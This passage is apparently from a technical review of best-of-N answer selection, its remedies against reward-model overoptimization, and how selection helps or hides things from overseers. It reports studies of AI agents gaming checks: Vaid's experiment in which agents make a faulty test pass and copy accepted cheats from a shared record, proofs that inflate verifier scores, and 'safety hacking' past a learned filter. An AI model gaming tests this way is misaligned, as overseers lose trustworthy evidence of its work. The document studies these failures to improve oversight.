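With the weak reward model, the χ² rule made small gains where best-of-N made losses. With the better reward model, it gained less than best-of-N, though only the Mistral difference is clearly larger than the margin of error. The results on MATH with Mistral followed the same pattern. With OASST, best-of-N lost 20.1% and the χ² rule gained 10.3%. With ArmoRM, best-of-N gained 102.1% and the χ² rule gained 91.4%.

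On one GSM8K problem that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ArmoRM rated the best correct answer above every wrong one. In such a case, extra candidates can only help, and the χ² rule's conservatism brings no benefit.

The comparison also favours the χ² rule, because it uses the best $\beta$ for each case but fixes $N$ at 8,192. When Huang and colleagues tuned $N$ too, the two methods did about equally well, and Sriraman and Block think tuned best-of-N mostly came out ahead. Huang and colleagues expect their rule to have a larger advantage on tasks where answers are not simply right or wrong. Their one test of this kind, with 128 open-ended prompts, was too noisy to show which method was better.

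The ideal $\beta$ is roughly $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, but developers rarely know $\varepsilon$ or $C$. Choosing $\beta$ badly is less dangerous than choosing $N$ badly in best-of-N, because for any fixed $\beta$, expected quality cannot fall below a certain level, however large the pool. In the experiments, a fairly wide range of $\beta$ values reduced the decline, but avoiding it entirely usually took some tuning.

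Sriraman and Block propose a much simpler rule. For a chosen number $M$, the program draws $N$ candidates and returns one at random from the top $N/M$ (rounded up) by score. With $M = 10$ and 1,000 candidates, it picks from the best 100. For a large pool, this is equivalent to the resampling program described earlier that accepts only answers above a fixed rank. No answer becomes more than about $M$ times as likely as it was under the generator, whereas best-of-N can make an answer up to $N$ times as likely.

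In the example with 1% exploits, a random pick from the top tenth is an exploit 10% of the time, and expected quality is 0.86, higher than best-of-N achieves with any number of candidates. The rule protects against an overly large $N$, but $M$ can still be too large. With $M = 100$, every answer in the top group is an exploit and expected quality is zero.

It also uses only the order of the scores, so it suits reward models whose scale is arbitrary. Doubling every score would change the output of soft best-of-N and the χ² rule but not of this one. Sriraman and Block prove that the win-rate it loses is at most a constant times what tuned best-of-N loses, plus a term that shrinks like $1/N$. They also construct cases in which the χ² rule loses many times more. Their paper has no experiments, and they expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where protection against a large $N$ isn't needed.

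With $M$ or $\beta$ fixed, enlarging an already large pool does no harm but brings almost no benefit. A developer who wants better answers from more computing still has to raise $M$ or lower $\beta$, which brings back the risk of overoptimization.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

The χ² rule and the random pick from the top group treat two candidates with the same score identically, even if one is an ordinary solution and the other is unlike anything the reward model usually sees. *From Curiosity to Caution*, of which Block is also an author, tries to distinguish them. It subtracts a penalty from each score and then runs best-of-N as usual:

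$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x, y) = \hat r(x, y) - \gamma\, \lVert P(x, y) - T(x, y) \rVert^2.$$

$T(x, y)$ is a set of activations from inside the reward model, and $P(x, y)$ is another network's prediction of them. Developers train the predictor on the generator's ordinary answers, which need no correctness labels. It should predict well for familiar answers and badly for strange ones, so its error measures how strange an answer is. This reverses a technique called curiosity, which rewards a learning system for reaching situations where its predictions fail.

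The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator, OASST as the reward model and up to 512 candidates. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test whether the penalty carries over to new problems. BIG-Bench Hard includes problems outside mathematics. Each cell shows the highest accuracy for any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy with 512.

| Benchmark | Score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
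|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three benchmarks but did not eliminate it. The paper describes accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with $N$, but its results include a fall of 1.5 points from the peak. The reported gain of 15.5% is relative and compares the cautious rule at its peak with best-of-N at 512 candidates. With 512 candidates for both, the difference is still a substantial 9.6 percentage points.

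On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar-looking answer worked better. On BIG-Bench Hard, this also beat a single random answer. The best weight for the penalty therefore depends on how bad the reward model is. On GSM8K, the best weight was 60–80% of the total, while on the other benchmarks it was 100%. A developer would need some labelled answers to find the right weight.

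Part of the improvement may come from detecting bad formatting. The prompt required the final answer in a fixed format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that ignored the format near the top of 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted solution rose from 976th to first. Missing formatting helps identify bad answers on this benchmark, but it may be a poor guide to quality elsewhere.

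Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's activations more accurately but led to worse selection, because they also predicted the activations for strange answers well. With 512 candidates, accuracy was 81.0% when the predictor learned to imitate the reward model, but at most 74.9% when it learned to imitate a randomly initialised network. The penalty needs only a little extra computation per candidate and no extra candidates.

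### Requiring several candidates to agree

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, measure a final answer's familiarity by the share of candidate solutions that reach it. Their program discards any answer whose share is below a threshold $\alpha$ and returns the remaining answer with the highest score. In their experiments, an answer's score is the average score of all the solutions that reach it.

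The filter works because a scorer can't be badly wrong about a common answer if it is accurate on average. Suppose its mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$. An answer with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ contributes that probability times its own squared error to the mean, so its error is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}} \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

as long as its probability is at least $\alpha$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, no surviving answer can be misrated by more than 0.25 (ignoring the difference between an answer's probability and its share of the pool). For a rarer answer, with a probability of one in 400, the error could be as large as 1.

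Di and colleagues prove that the rule achieves the best possible guarantee, up to constants, when there is a single best answer and $\alpha$ is three-quarters of the generator's probability of giving it. That probability is unknown for a new question and varies widely between questions. The program discards the right answer if $\alpha$ is too high and filters out very little if $\alpha$ is too low.

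Best-of-Majority was tested on the 2024 AIME problems, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and between 100 and 2,000 candidates. Best-of-N tended to get worse as the pool grew, and majority voting performed poorly throughout. With 200 or more candidates, Best-of-Majority beat both and did not decline significantly. The threshold was only 0.5%, so in a pool of 2,000 an answer had to appear more than 10 times to qualify. On GSM8K with a smaller model, the rule only matched best-of-N. Like voting, it needs final answers that a program can match to one another.

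Reward model ensembles, an older remedy, favor answers that several reward models agree are good. Each answer receives the lowest of the models' scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al.) argued that ensembles reduce reward hacking, and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al.) concluded that they do not eliminate it.

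Shared errors explain why an ensemble can fail. If three reward models each overrate 1% of answers, and their errors are independent, all three will overrate only one answer in a million. If they all overrate the same padded answers, taking the lowest score protects no better than using one model. Kohli's panel of nine judges was equivalent to about two independent ones, which suggests that shared errors are common. Adding models also increases the scoring needed for every candidate.

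### What each rule needs to know

Each of these rules removes the need to know the right $N$, but depends on something else that is also unknown. The table leaves out Best-of-Poisson because its only setting is the average pool size.

| Rule | What a good setting depends on | Extra cost | What happens as the pool grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N | true-quality labels | almost none | quality levels off, possibly at a poor level |
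| χ² rule | scorer's error and generator's coverage, or labels | sorting, and perhaps a second batch | quality stays above a guaranteed level |
| Random pick from the top group | scorer's pairwise error and generator's coverage, or labels | almost none | win-rate stays above a guaranteed level |
| Caution | how far to trust the scorer | training and running a predictor | a smaller decline in tests |
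| Best-of-Majority | how often the generator gives the right answer | matching final answers | no significant decline in the AIME test |
| Ensemble | which errors the reward models share | extra scoring for each added model | shared errors can still cause a decline |

The quality that the χ² rule guarantees can also be too low to be useful. If the scorer is inaccurate enough, the rule's bound allows answers of almost any quality, and the guarantee is only that a larger pool won't push quality below that low level.

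A developer with enough labelled answers to tune $\lambda$, $\beta$ or $M$ could instead use them to choose $N$ for ordinary best-of-N, and the experiments give little reason to expect much worse results. The cautious rules are most useful when the best $N$ differs between prompts or the generator changes often, because a single tuned $N$ is then unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* makes a stronger case for replacing best-of-N, because its rule was more accurate on GSM8K than best-of-N was at any $N$.

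### What happens to rare, excellent answers

Rules that distrust unusual answers or limit the influence of high scores can also reject the best answer in the pool. Suppose that one answer in a thousand gets a score of 1, while the rest are worth between 0 and 0.1, evenly spread, and get scores equal to their quality. The rare answer might be outstanding, with a true quality of 1, or it might be a worthless exploit. For a very large pool, the results are:

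| Rule | Chance of returning the rare answer | Expected quality if it is outstanding | Expected quality if it is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Soft best-of-N, λ = 10 | 93% | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| χ² rule, β = 0.03 | 3% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Random pick from the top tenth | 1% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The scores are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only scores can distinguish them. Soft best-of-N offers little protection here because its exponential weights let one very high score outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. The χ² rule and the random pick from the top group protect against the exploit but almost never return the outstanding answer.

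Which mistake is worse depends on the task. With these numbers, the cautious rules gain less than 0.1 if the rare answer is an exploit and lose about 0.9 if it is outstanding, because the ordinary answers are nearly worthless. If the ordinary answers were already good, or if an exploit could do serious harm, the case for caution would be much stronger. A mathematician searching for one valid proof can tolerate many failures, but a patient asking about drug doses gains little from a brilliant answer and could be seriously harmed by a dangerous one.

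The penalty in *From Curiosity to Caution* adds information to the score, but only about how familiar an answer looks. Its main test was on grade-school problems, where correct solutions usually look conventional. An original proof might look as unfamiliar to the predictor as an exploit does.

Frequency filters carry the same risk on hard problems. For some MATH problems, Brown and colleagues' generator needed hundreds or thousands of samples to produce a correct answer. A filter that removes such rare answers would be right to reject lucky guesses, but it might also reject answers that came from sound solutions.

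Zhao and colleagues described an AIME problem for which only one of 200 solutions was correct. A filter that required an answer to appear at least twice would have discarded the correct one before scoring, whereas best-of-N could select it because the scorer was good.

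## Selection in working systems

A program that only picks among finished answers can return a rare, excellent one only if the generator writes it all in one attempt. Systems that write mathematical proofs often repair promising attempts before they choose. One is MaxProof, which the Chinese company MiniMax built around its general-purpose model M3. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the full pipeline.

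### Writing, repairing and ranking proofs

M3 does every job in the pipeline, under different prompts:

1. M3 writes 32 proofs of the same problem.
2. It checks each proof four times, listing the errors and giving a score out of 7. The program keeps the lowest score and the critique that came with it.
3. The program picks four high-scoring but imperfect proofs, avoiding near-duplicates. M3 writes two new versions of each, one that fixes the listed errors and one that tries a different route. It also reads short summaries of the other proofs.
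4. M3 checks the new versions, and they join the pool. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for up to ten rounds, or until two proofs have a perfect score.
5. The top four proofs enter a knockout tournament, in which M3 votes three times on each pair.

A run of all ten rounds produces 112 proofs and 448 checks. Chen and colleagues tested the system on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), each worth 42 points. The table shows the total score for the six problems in each contest.

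| Contest | One attempt | Best of the first 32 proofs | Best proof in the final pool | Proof the system chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 27 | 24 | 35 | 35 |
| USAMO 2026 | 26 | 36 | 40 | 36 |

The chosen proofs would have earned a gold medal in both contests, but the gains came from different steps. On the USAMO, the best of the first 32 proofs already totalled 36 points, so a perfect selector could have reached the final score without any repairs. According to the paper's notes, however, later repairs solved one of the problems. On the IMO, repair mattered much more. The best first proofs totalled less than the single-attempt score, so the two figures probably come from different runs.

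The tournament lost four points on one USAMO problem because M3 selected a proof worth 2 out of 7, based on its style, over an eighth-round rewrite worth 6.

It is also unclear whether the verifier had a reference solution in these runs. The paper's algorithm gives it only the problem and the candidate, but the published prompt template includes a reference solution. If the verifier did have one, the results are weaker evidence of how well the method works on problems that nobody has solved.

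### Why the verifier is so strict

When MaxProof rejects a correct proof, it loses or delays one candidate among many, but if it overrates a flawed proof, it may build on the flaw in later rounds or stop too early. Accepting flawed proofs does even more damage in training, where MiniMax used verifier scores as rewards, because the model learns to write more proofs with the same flaw.

*MaxProof*, MiniMax's own account of the project, reports that in an earlier training run with a simpler verifier, the share of solutions that scored high in training but low with an independent scorer rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. The visible proofs nearly tripled in length, and the share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. A separate judge regraded 30 proofs that had received perfect scores and found only 17% of them fully correct.

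The second judge also made mistakes. One of the regraded proofs answers a question from IMO 2010 about whether certain moves can put an enormous number of coins into the last of six boxes. The proof correctly answers yes, but it asserts its central claim without proving it. The judge pointed out this gap, but it also marked the answer wrong, on the grounds that the moves preserve a weighted sum of the coins, up to multiples of 2011. In fact, taking a coin from the first box (weight 1) and adding two to the second (weight 2 each) raises the sum by 3.

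Keeping the lowest of several scores is a simple way to reduce false accepts. Suppose that one proof in ten is correct, and that a single check accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. Then only a third of accepted proofs are correct. If four checks make independent errors and all of them must accept, 66% of correct proofs and 0.16% of wrong ones pass, so 98% of accepted proofs are correct. But all of MaxProof's checks come from the same model, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

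Nvidia measured this trade-off in a similar system, which Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. It entered IMO 2026, where the official graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model write 384 first attempts per problem. Two of the versions then judge each proof eight times, and the system accepts it only if all 16 judgments give full marks. Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule and some alternatives on 300 proofs, using a jury of three models from other companies as the standard:

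| Rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 judgments by the more selective version | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| All 16 judgments by two versions | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 of the 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| At least 12 of the 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The system's rule rejects four in five correct proofs. This is tolerable because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can repair it, or submit it if it finds nothing better, whereas accepting an incorrect proof can end the search.

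Unanimous approval did not rule out shared errors. All three Nemotron versions gave full marks every time to one accepted proof that relied on an invalid symmetry argument, but the jury gave it zero. At the olympiad itself, both the system's judges and the jury overrated the proofs for two problems, and the official graders gave each one point.

Using different models helps with writing proofs. On 30 practice problems worth 210 points, a second batch of 128 attempts from one version raised the jury's total from 135 to 139. Using about the same number of tokens for 64 attempts from another version instead raised it to 159.

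Judging may also benefit from a second model. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a set of 300 proof tasks in theoretical computer science, reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated judgments were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so more checks by the same model add little. Critiques of another model's proofs separated correct from incorrect ones well, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. These results are evidence against MaxProof's decision to use one model for everything.

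### Proofs that Lean accepts

A formal proof checker removes the need for a judge model. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, a small program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) uses Lean to check proofs that a computer program meets its specification. A model writes five proofs for each task, and the first one Lean accepts becomes the main proof. This is accept-or-reject resampling in which the checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, as long as the proof adds no axioms.

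However, Lean guarantees only the theorem as stated. Someone still has to translate the intended claim into Lean, and a bad translation may be easy to prove. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does.

Lean doesn't rank valid proofs either, although some are more useful than others. The same study rewrites programs without changing what they do, then checks whether the old proofs still work. When one rewrite moved part of a program into a helper function, the reference proof failed but a proof by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B still passed. Since taking the first valid proof doesn't favour robust ones, the researchers repeated their comparisons with the shortest valid proof and with a random one.

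### What commercial products disclose

Companies reveal much less about the products they sell. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5* describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking run with parallel test-time compute, meaning that it runs several lines of work at once. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says the model uses parallel thinking to test several hypotheses at once, and Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* describes its successor in similar terms.

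None of these descriptions identifies what chooses the final answer. It could be a reward model, a vote, a separate judge or the generator after reading all the drafts. There may be no choice between finished answers. A longer description from Google, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Deep Think in the Gemini app*, mentions revising and combining ideas, so the final answer may match none of the drafts.

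The published scores don't isolate the effect of parallel work either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but the two systems differ in model version as well as mode.

The missing details matter for safety testing. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations for gpt-5-thinking-pro because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking a strong proxy. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a LessWrong post, objects that a later product, GPT-5.4 Pro, had no system card of its own. It argues that parallel computation can make a system more capable in dangerous areas.

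Selection can also change how often a behaviour appears. If a product used best-of-16 and its scorer favoured a harmful kind of answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts, users could see it in about one in 625 responses. A good scorer could make the same answer rarer. Outsiders can't tell which effect a product's selection has without knowing the selector. A commenter on the post suggests sampling the ordinary model many times and having a model choose the best response, but this would only approximate OpenAI's method.

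### Attempts that share their findings

Best-of-N keeps its attempts separate, so a discovery in one can't help another. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, let identical AI agents work on a task together. The agents posted results and failures to a shared log, and their instructions told them to adopt another agent's approach only if it was clearly better. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the agents had to work out by playing. On its 25 public games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the following results:

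| | 3 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Games solved by the best of the separate agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Games solved by a communicating team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Separate agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but matching their results with more separate agents would have taken about four to five times the teams' tokens. The five-agent teams' successes all came from four games. In one of these games, 65% of the teams succeeded, while all 64 attempts by single agents failed.

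On a packing puzzle, a team of agents got further by building on each other's ideas. One agent proposed putting each piece where it would touch the most occupied cells, but its program was slow. A second agent reimplemented the idea from the first agent's message and made a more thorough search fast enough to use. A third then added credit for touching the walls of the box. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 agents working alone.

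Communication between agents didn't always help. When five agents had to split one agent's budget of moves, they did worse than a single agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, a team of two beat a single attempt but did no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues suggest that agents benefit from sharing when they can reliably measure whether a change is an improvement, and that Terminal-Bench may not provide such feedback.

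### How a cheat spreads

If the measure is faulty, agents can share ways to exploit it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning that wrong answer.

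When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Seeing the cheat explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, with no example to copy. A fairer measure of the effect of exposure comes from an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, in which going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

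Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them, probably because even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the test. A reviewer model rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated too. When the record noted that an audit had reversed an acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

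Agents that read earlier attempts and their verdicts don't produce independent candidates. The success formula for resampling assumes that each attempt has the same chance of being correct, or of fooling the verifier, whatever happened before. If four separate agents each cheat 7% of the time, all four cheat about once in 40,000 runs. If the first agent still cheats 7% of the time, but each later agent cheats 94% of the time after seeing that cheat accepted, all four cheat in about 6% of runs. In those runs, a selection program has no honest candidate to choose, and the agreement between the four is little more evidence than a single answer.

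MaxProof has a milder version of this problem. It requires two proofs with perfect scores because two false accepts should be less likely than one. But it repairs proofs using summaries of other candidates and critiques from the same verifier that will score the repaired versions. A repair could therefore pass by removing the passage the verifier criticized, without fixing the argument.

Park and colleagues' teams also gave up independence, but they benefited because the score in the packing puzzle measured what the researchers wanted, so copying a high-scoring method spread real progress. The faulty test in Vaid's problems rewarded cheating. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. No one has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop cheating from spreading.

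## What selection gives an overseer, and what it leaves hidden

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, so someone has to decide what those tests should require. Selection lets an overseer make that decision outside the model. The overseer can change the standard without retraining the generator, and can set hard checks that every answer must pass regardless of its other merits. Selection also lets the program keep a record of every candidate and its score, and return nothing when no candidate is good enough.

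The value of all four depends on how the scorer treats the behaviour that worries the overseer.

### How often an unwanted behaviour gets through

Suppose 10% of a generator's answers contain a fault, such as an invented source. The table shows how often best-of-N returns an answer with that fault when the candidates are independent.

| How the scorer treats the fault | $N = 1$ | $N = 8$ | $N = 64$ |
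|---|---|---|---|
| Always ranks it last | 10% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in $10^{64}$ |
| Does not detect it | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Always ranks it first | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| Detects nine in ten cases and ranks those last | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

If the scorer always ranks faulty answers last, the program returns one only when all eight candidates are faulty, which has probability $0.1^8$. If the scorer always ranks them first, the program returns one whenever any candidate is faulty, which has probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%.

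The last row is closer to what a developer can expect from a good scorer. One answer in a hundred has a fault that the scorer misses, and the program is as likely to choose any one of these answers as any one of the 90% that have no fault. It therefore returns a faulty answer $0.01/0.91 = 1.1\%$ of the time, and drawing more candidates does not lower this rate.

The figure of one in 100 million also assumes that the generator makes the mistake equally often on every prompt. Suppose instead that the generator always makes the mistake on 1% of prompts and makes it 9.1% of the time on the rest. The average is still 10%, but best-of-8 with a perfect scorer returns a faulty answer 1% of the time, a million times more often than under the first assumption.

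One scorer can belong in different rows for different behaviours, or for the same behaviour on different prompts. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored sycophantic answers higher on some questions and honest corrections higher on others.

### Keeping the rejected candidates

The record of rejected candidates helps most with behaviour that selection hides. If a generator produces a fault in one draft out of ten and the scorer always ranks those drafts last, someone who reads only the returned answers will almost never see the fault, but could find it in the rejected candidates. The fault will reach users at its full rate if the developer later offers the model without selection or switches to a scorer that misses it.

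The rejected candidates also give the overseer a larger sample. Suppose a behaviour appears once in 2,000 answers and the overseer can recognise it. The chance of finding at least one case is 39% among 1,000 returned answers, assuming selection has not changed the rate, and 98% among all 8,000 candidates for the same requests. A person or an automated system has to read the extra 7,000 answers.

An auditor who has the candidates, their scores and the selection rule can reconstruct exactly why an answer was chosen, but not why the generator wrote it. For example, the auditor may see from a log that one program won because it passed every test, but not whether the generator wrote it to solve the task or merely to satisfy the tests. Interpretability methods can find some signals of a coming decision in the activations, but a log of text and scores does not include activations.

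A log of separate checks is more informative than a single score. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, consider tasks where nobody can verify a whole answer but some of its claims can be checked. Their examples are questions about medical images, where a candidate may name the type of scan correctly and describe a finding that isn't there. The method works as follows:

1. The generator writes 16 candidates, and the program ranks them by how often each answer occurs.
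2. The program lists the claims that the candidates make and marks whether each candidate asserts a claim, denies it or doesn't address it.
3. It estimates which check is most likely to improve the final choice for its cost, and runs that check.
4. It raises the scores of the candidates that the result supports and lowers those of the candidates it contradicts, then repeats step 3 until the budget runs out or no check seems worthwhile.

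The user gets the winning answer and a log of every check. The log records each check's source, its result, the resources it used and the candidates it affected. Sharing checks between candidates can save a lot of work. In an idealised case with 64 candidates, one for each combination of six yes-or-no claims, checking each claim once identifies the right candidate in six checks. Testing whole candidates would take about 60 checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

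However, the program spends its budget on checks that could change the winner. If every leading candidate makes the same false claim, checking it would lower all their scores together, so the program is unlikely to check it. An overseer would want to know about that claim, and may need a separate budget for checking what the candidates agree on. The log is also only as reliable as its checks, which were done by a 235-billion-parameter model in the main experiments.

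Coverage limited what any selection could achieve. On the four sets of medical questions, it ranged from 61.5% to 82.1% with 16 candidates.

### Changing the standard

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how much the choice of scorer can matter when nothing else changes. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. A learned safety filter, Llama Guard 3, removed the answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model chose among the rest. A separate classifier then checked whether the chosen answer was actually safe.

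With a single candidate, the classifier labeled 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter unsafe. With 256 candidates, the share rose to 13.4% when the reward model Beaver ranked them and fell to 6.8% when another reward model, Skywork, did. The two runs used the same candidates, filter decisions and classifier labels, so only the ranking could have caused the difference.

An overseer who has kept old candidate answers could use the same design to test a new scorer before anyone relies on it. The result would apply only to the generator that wrote those answers, and the pass mark may need to be reset when the generator changes.

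Small adjustments to a standard can have little effect. In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) built a system in which a few hard checks remove candidates and a weighted sum of softer checks ranks the rest. A language model reads each task and sets the weights, including extra penalties for safety problems. Giving every check the same weight worked about as well. In the secure programming tests, setting all the safety penalties to zero gave identical results. The penalties affected the selection in only two of 14 combinations of generator and benchmark.

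Ramesh and Huang argue that new weights rarely change the winner because the candidates that survive the hard checks have very similar scores on the soft ones. An overseer who doubles the weight on safety should therefore rerun the selection on stored candidates to see whether the winners change.

Standards that are easy to change also carry a risk, because a developer under commercial pressure can loosen a threshold as quickly as an overseer can tighten it. Outsiders who see only the returned answers may not notice. The record helps here only if it shows which version of the standard applied to each answer.

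### Returning nothing

Best-of-N always returns an answer, even if all the candidates are bad. A system can return no answer only if it has a verifier that rejects bad candidates or a score with a meaningful pass mark. The raw score of a reward model trained on comparisons has no such mark.

Ramesh and Huang's results show how this option can help and how it can distort a measurement. They used CWEval, a set of 25 Python tasks with separate tests for whether a program works and whether it is secure. Each generator wrote eight programs per task. The hard checks required a program to have valid syntax, import its modules and run once on sample input.

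| Generator | Safety, first program | Safety, selected program | Working and safe, first program | Working and safe, selected program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Codestral | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

The largest safety gain was 0.28, for Qwen3-Coder. But on four of the 25 tasks, none of its programs passed the hard checks, so the system returned nothing and received a perfect safety score of 1.00 on each. If those tasks had scored zero, the overall safety score would have been 0.78 and the gain 0.12. The combined measure in the last two columns avoids this problem because returning nothing scores zero.

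The reasons for a rejection can be useful too. Ramesh and Huang sent a summary of the failed checks back to Qwen3-Coder and let it revise each program once. This rescued three of the four tasks, all of which had failed because of a missing import, and raised the combined score from 0.75 to 0.85. The safety score fell from 0.94 to 0.92 because the system lost the automatic credit for returning nothing. The fourth task shows that a hard check can reject good work for reasons unrelated to its quality. The revised program was correct, but the system's test environment blocked a file operation that the benchmark allows.

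The person or program that receives an empty result also has to handle it properly. A program that keeps sampling answers until one passes can no longer return nothing.

### Checks that every answer must pass

A hard check is valuable because it rejects any answer that fails it, however high the answer's score. Suppose a check stops nine in ten of the faulty answers in the earlier example and accepts all the others, and the scorer always prefers a faulty answer. With eight candidates, the program returns a faulty answer 7.7% of the time instead of 57%. But the protection weakens as the pool grows, and with 84 candidates the rate is back to 57%.

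Wachi and colleagues call it safety hacking when the program selects an unsafe answer that passes the learned safety filter. They prove that this can become almost certain for a large enough pool, even if the filter makes very few mistakes. In their simplest case, a share $\varepsilon$ of answers are unsafe but pass the filter, and the scorer ranks them above all others. The chance of returning one from a pool of $N$ answers is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N$, the same formula that gave 57%.

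The experiment shows that most of the harm came from how the scorer ranked the answers. With Beaver and 256 candidates, only 1.6% of selections were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter. Another 11.7% were unsafe because an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones available. With Skywork, 5.3% were unsafe for this second reason.

The χ² rule, one of the remedies for reward hacking, limits how strongly the scorer can favour the unsafe answers that get through, but it does not remove them. With Skywork, adding the rule did slightly worse than plain best-of-N, returning unsafe answers 8.7% of the time instead of 6.8%. These rates depend on the classifier's labels, and the prompts were adversarial, so ordinary users would see far fewer unsafe answers.

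Ramesh and Huang credit the gains in their experiments mainly to hard checks combined with a comparison of the answers that pass them. This is hard to confirm from the CWEval results. None of the three hard checks tests for security, and the soft checks included the benchmark's own functional and security tests. The system therefore chose programs partly by the tests later used to grade them. A developer with new tasks would have no such tests unless someone wrote them first.

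Similar problems affect their largest combined gain, from 0.58 to 0.79, on questions that a model had to answer from supplied documents. One soft check there compared each candidate with facts taken from the reference answer. Hard checks alone did not always help. When Qwen3-32B answered the same kind of questions, picking at random from the answers that passed the hard checks scored 0.77, compared with 0.80 for taking the first answer.

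A robotics test shows the difference between hard and soft checks. A model wrote plans for a robot arm in 15 simulated scenes, some with fragile objects. In two scenes, none of the main generator's 12 plans was safe. The system still returned an unsafe plan in both, because the distance to fragile objects was only a soft check. With a hard minimum distance, it would have returned no plan.

Hard checks that are sound, meaning they never accept a wrong answer, also set a limit that better search can't change. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, demonstrates this with small Boolean programs whose correctness a computer can test completely. For the largest set, a search that learned from failed attempts needed about 10 calls to the verifier on average, while blind search needed 1,094, but both could find the same 2,187 programs. Lu had to change the permissions to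 obtain a program outside a restricted set.

An overseer with such a check can therefore improve the generator without widening what the system is allowed to output. Learned filters don't give this guarantee, because a better search may find more of the wrong answers they accept. Lu also notes that agreement between repeated calls to a learned judge doesn't show that the judge is sound, and judges often share errors.

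### Reducing the pile for human reviewers

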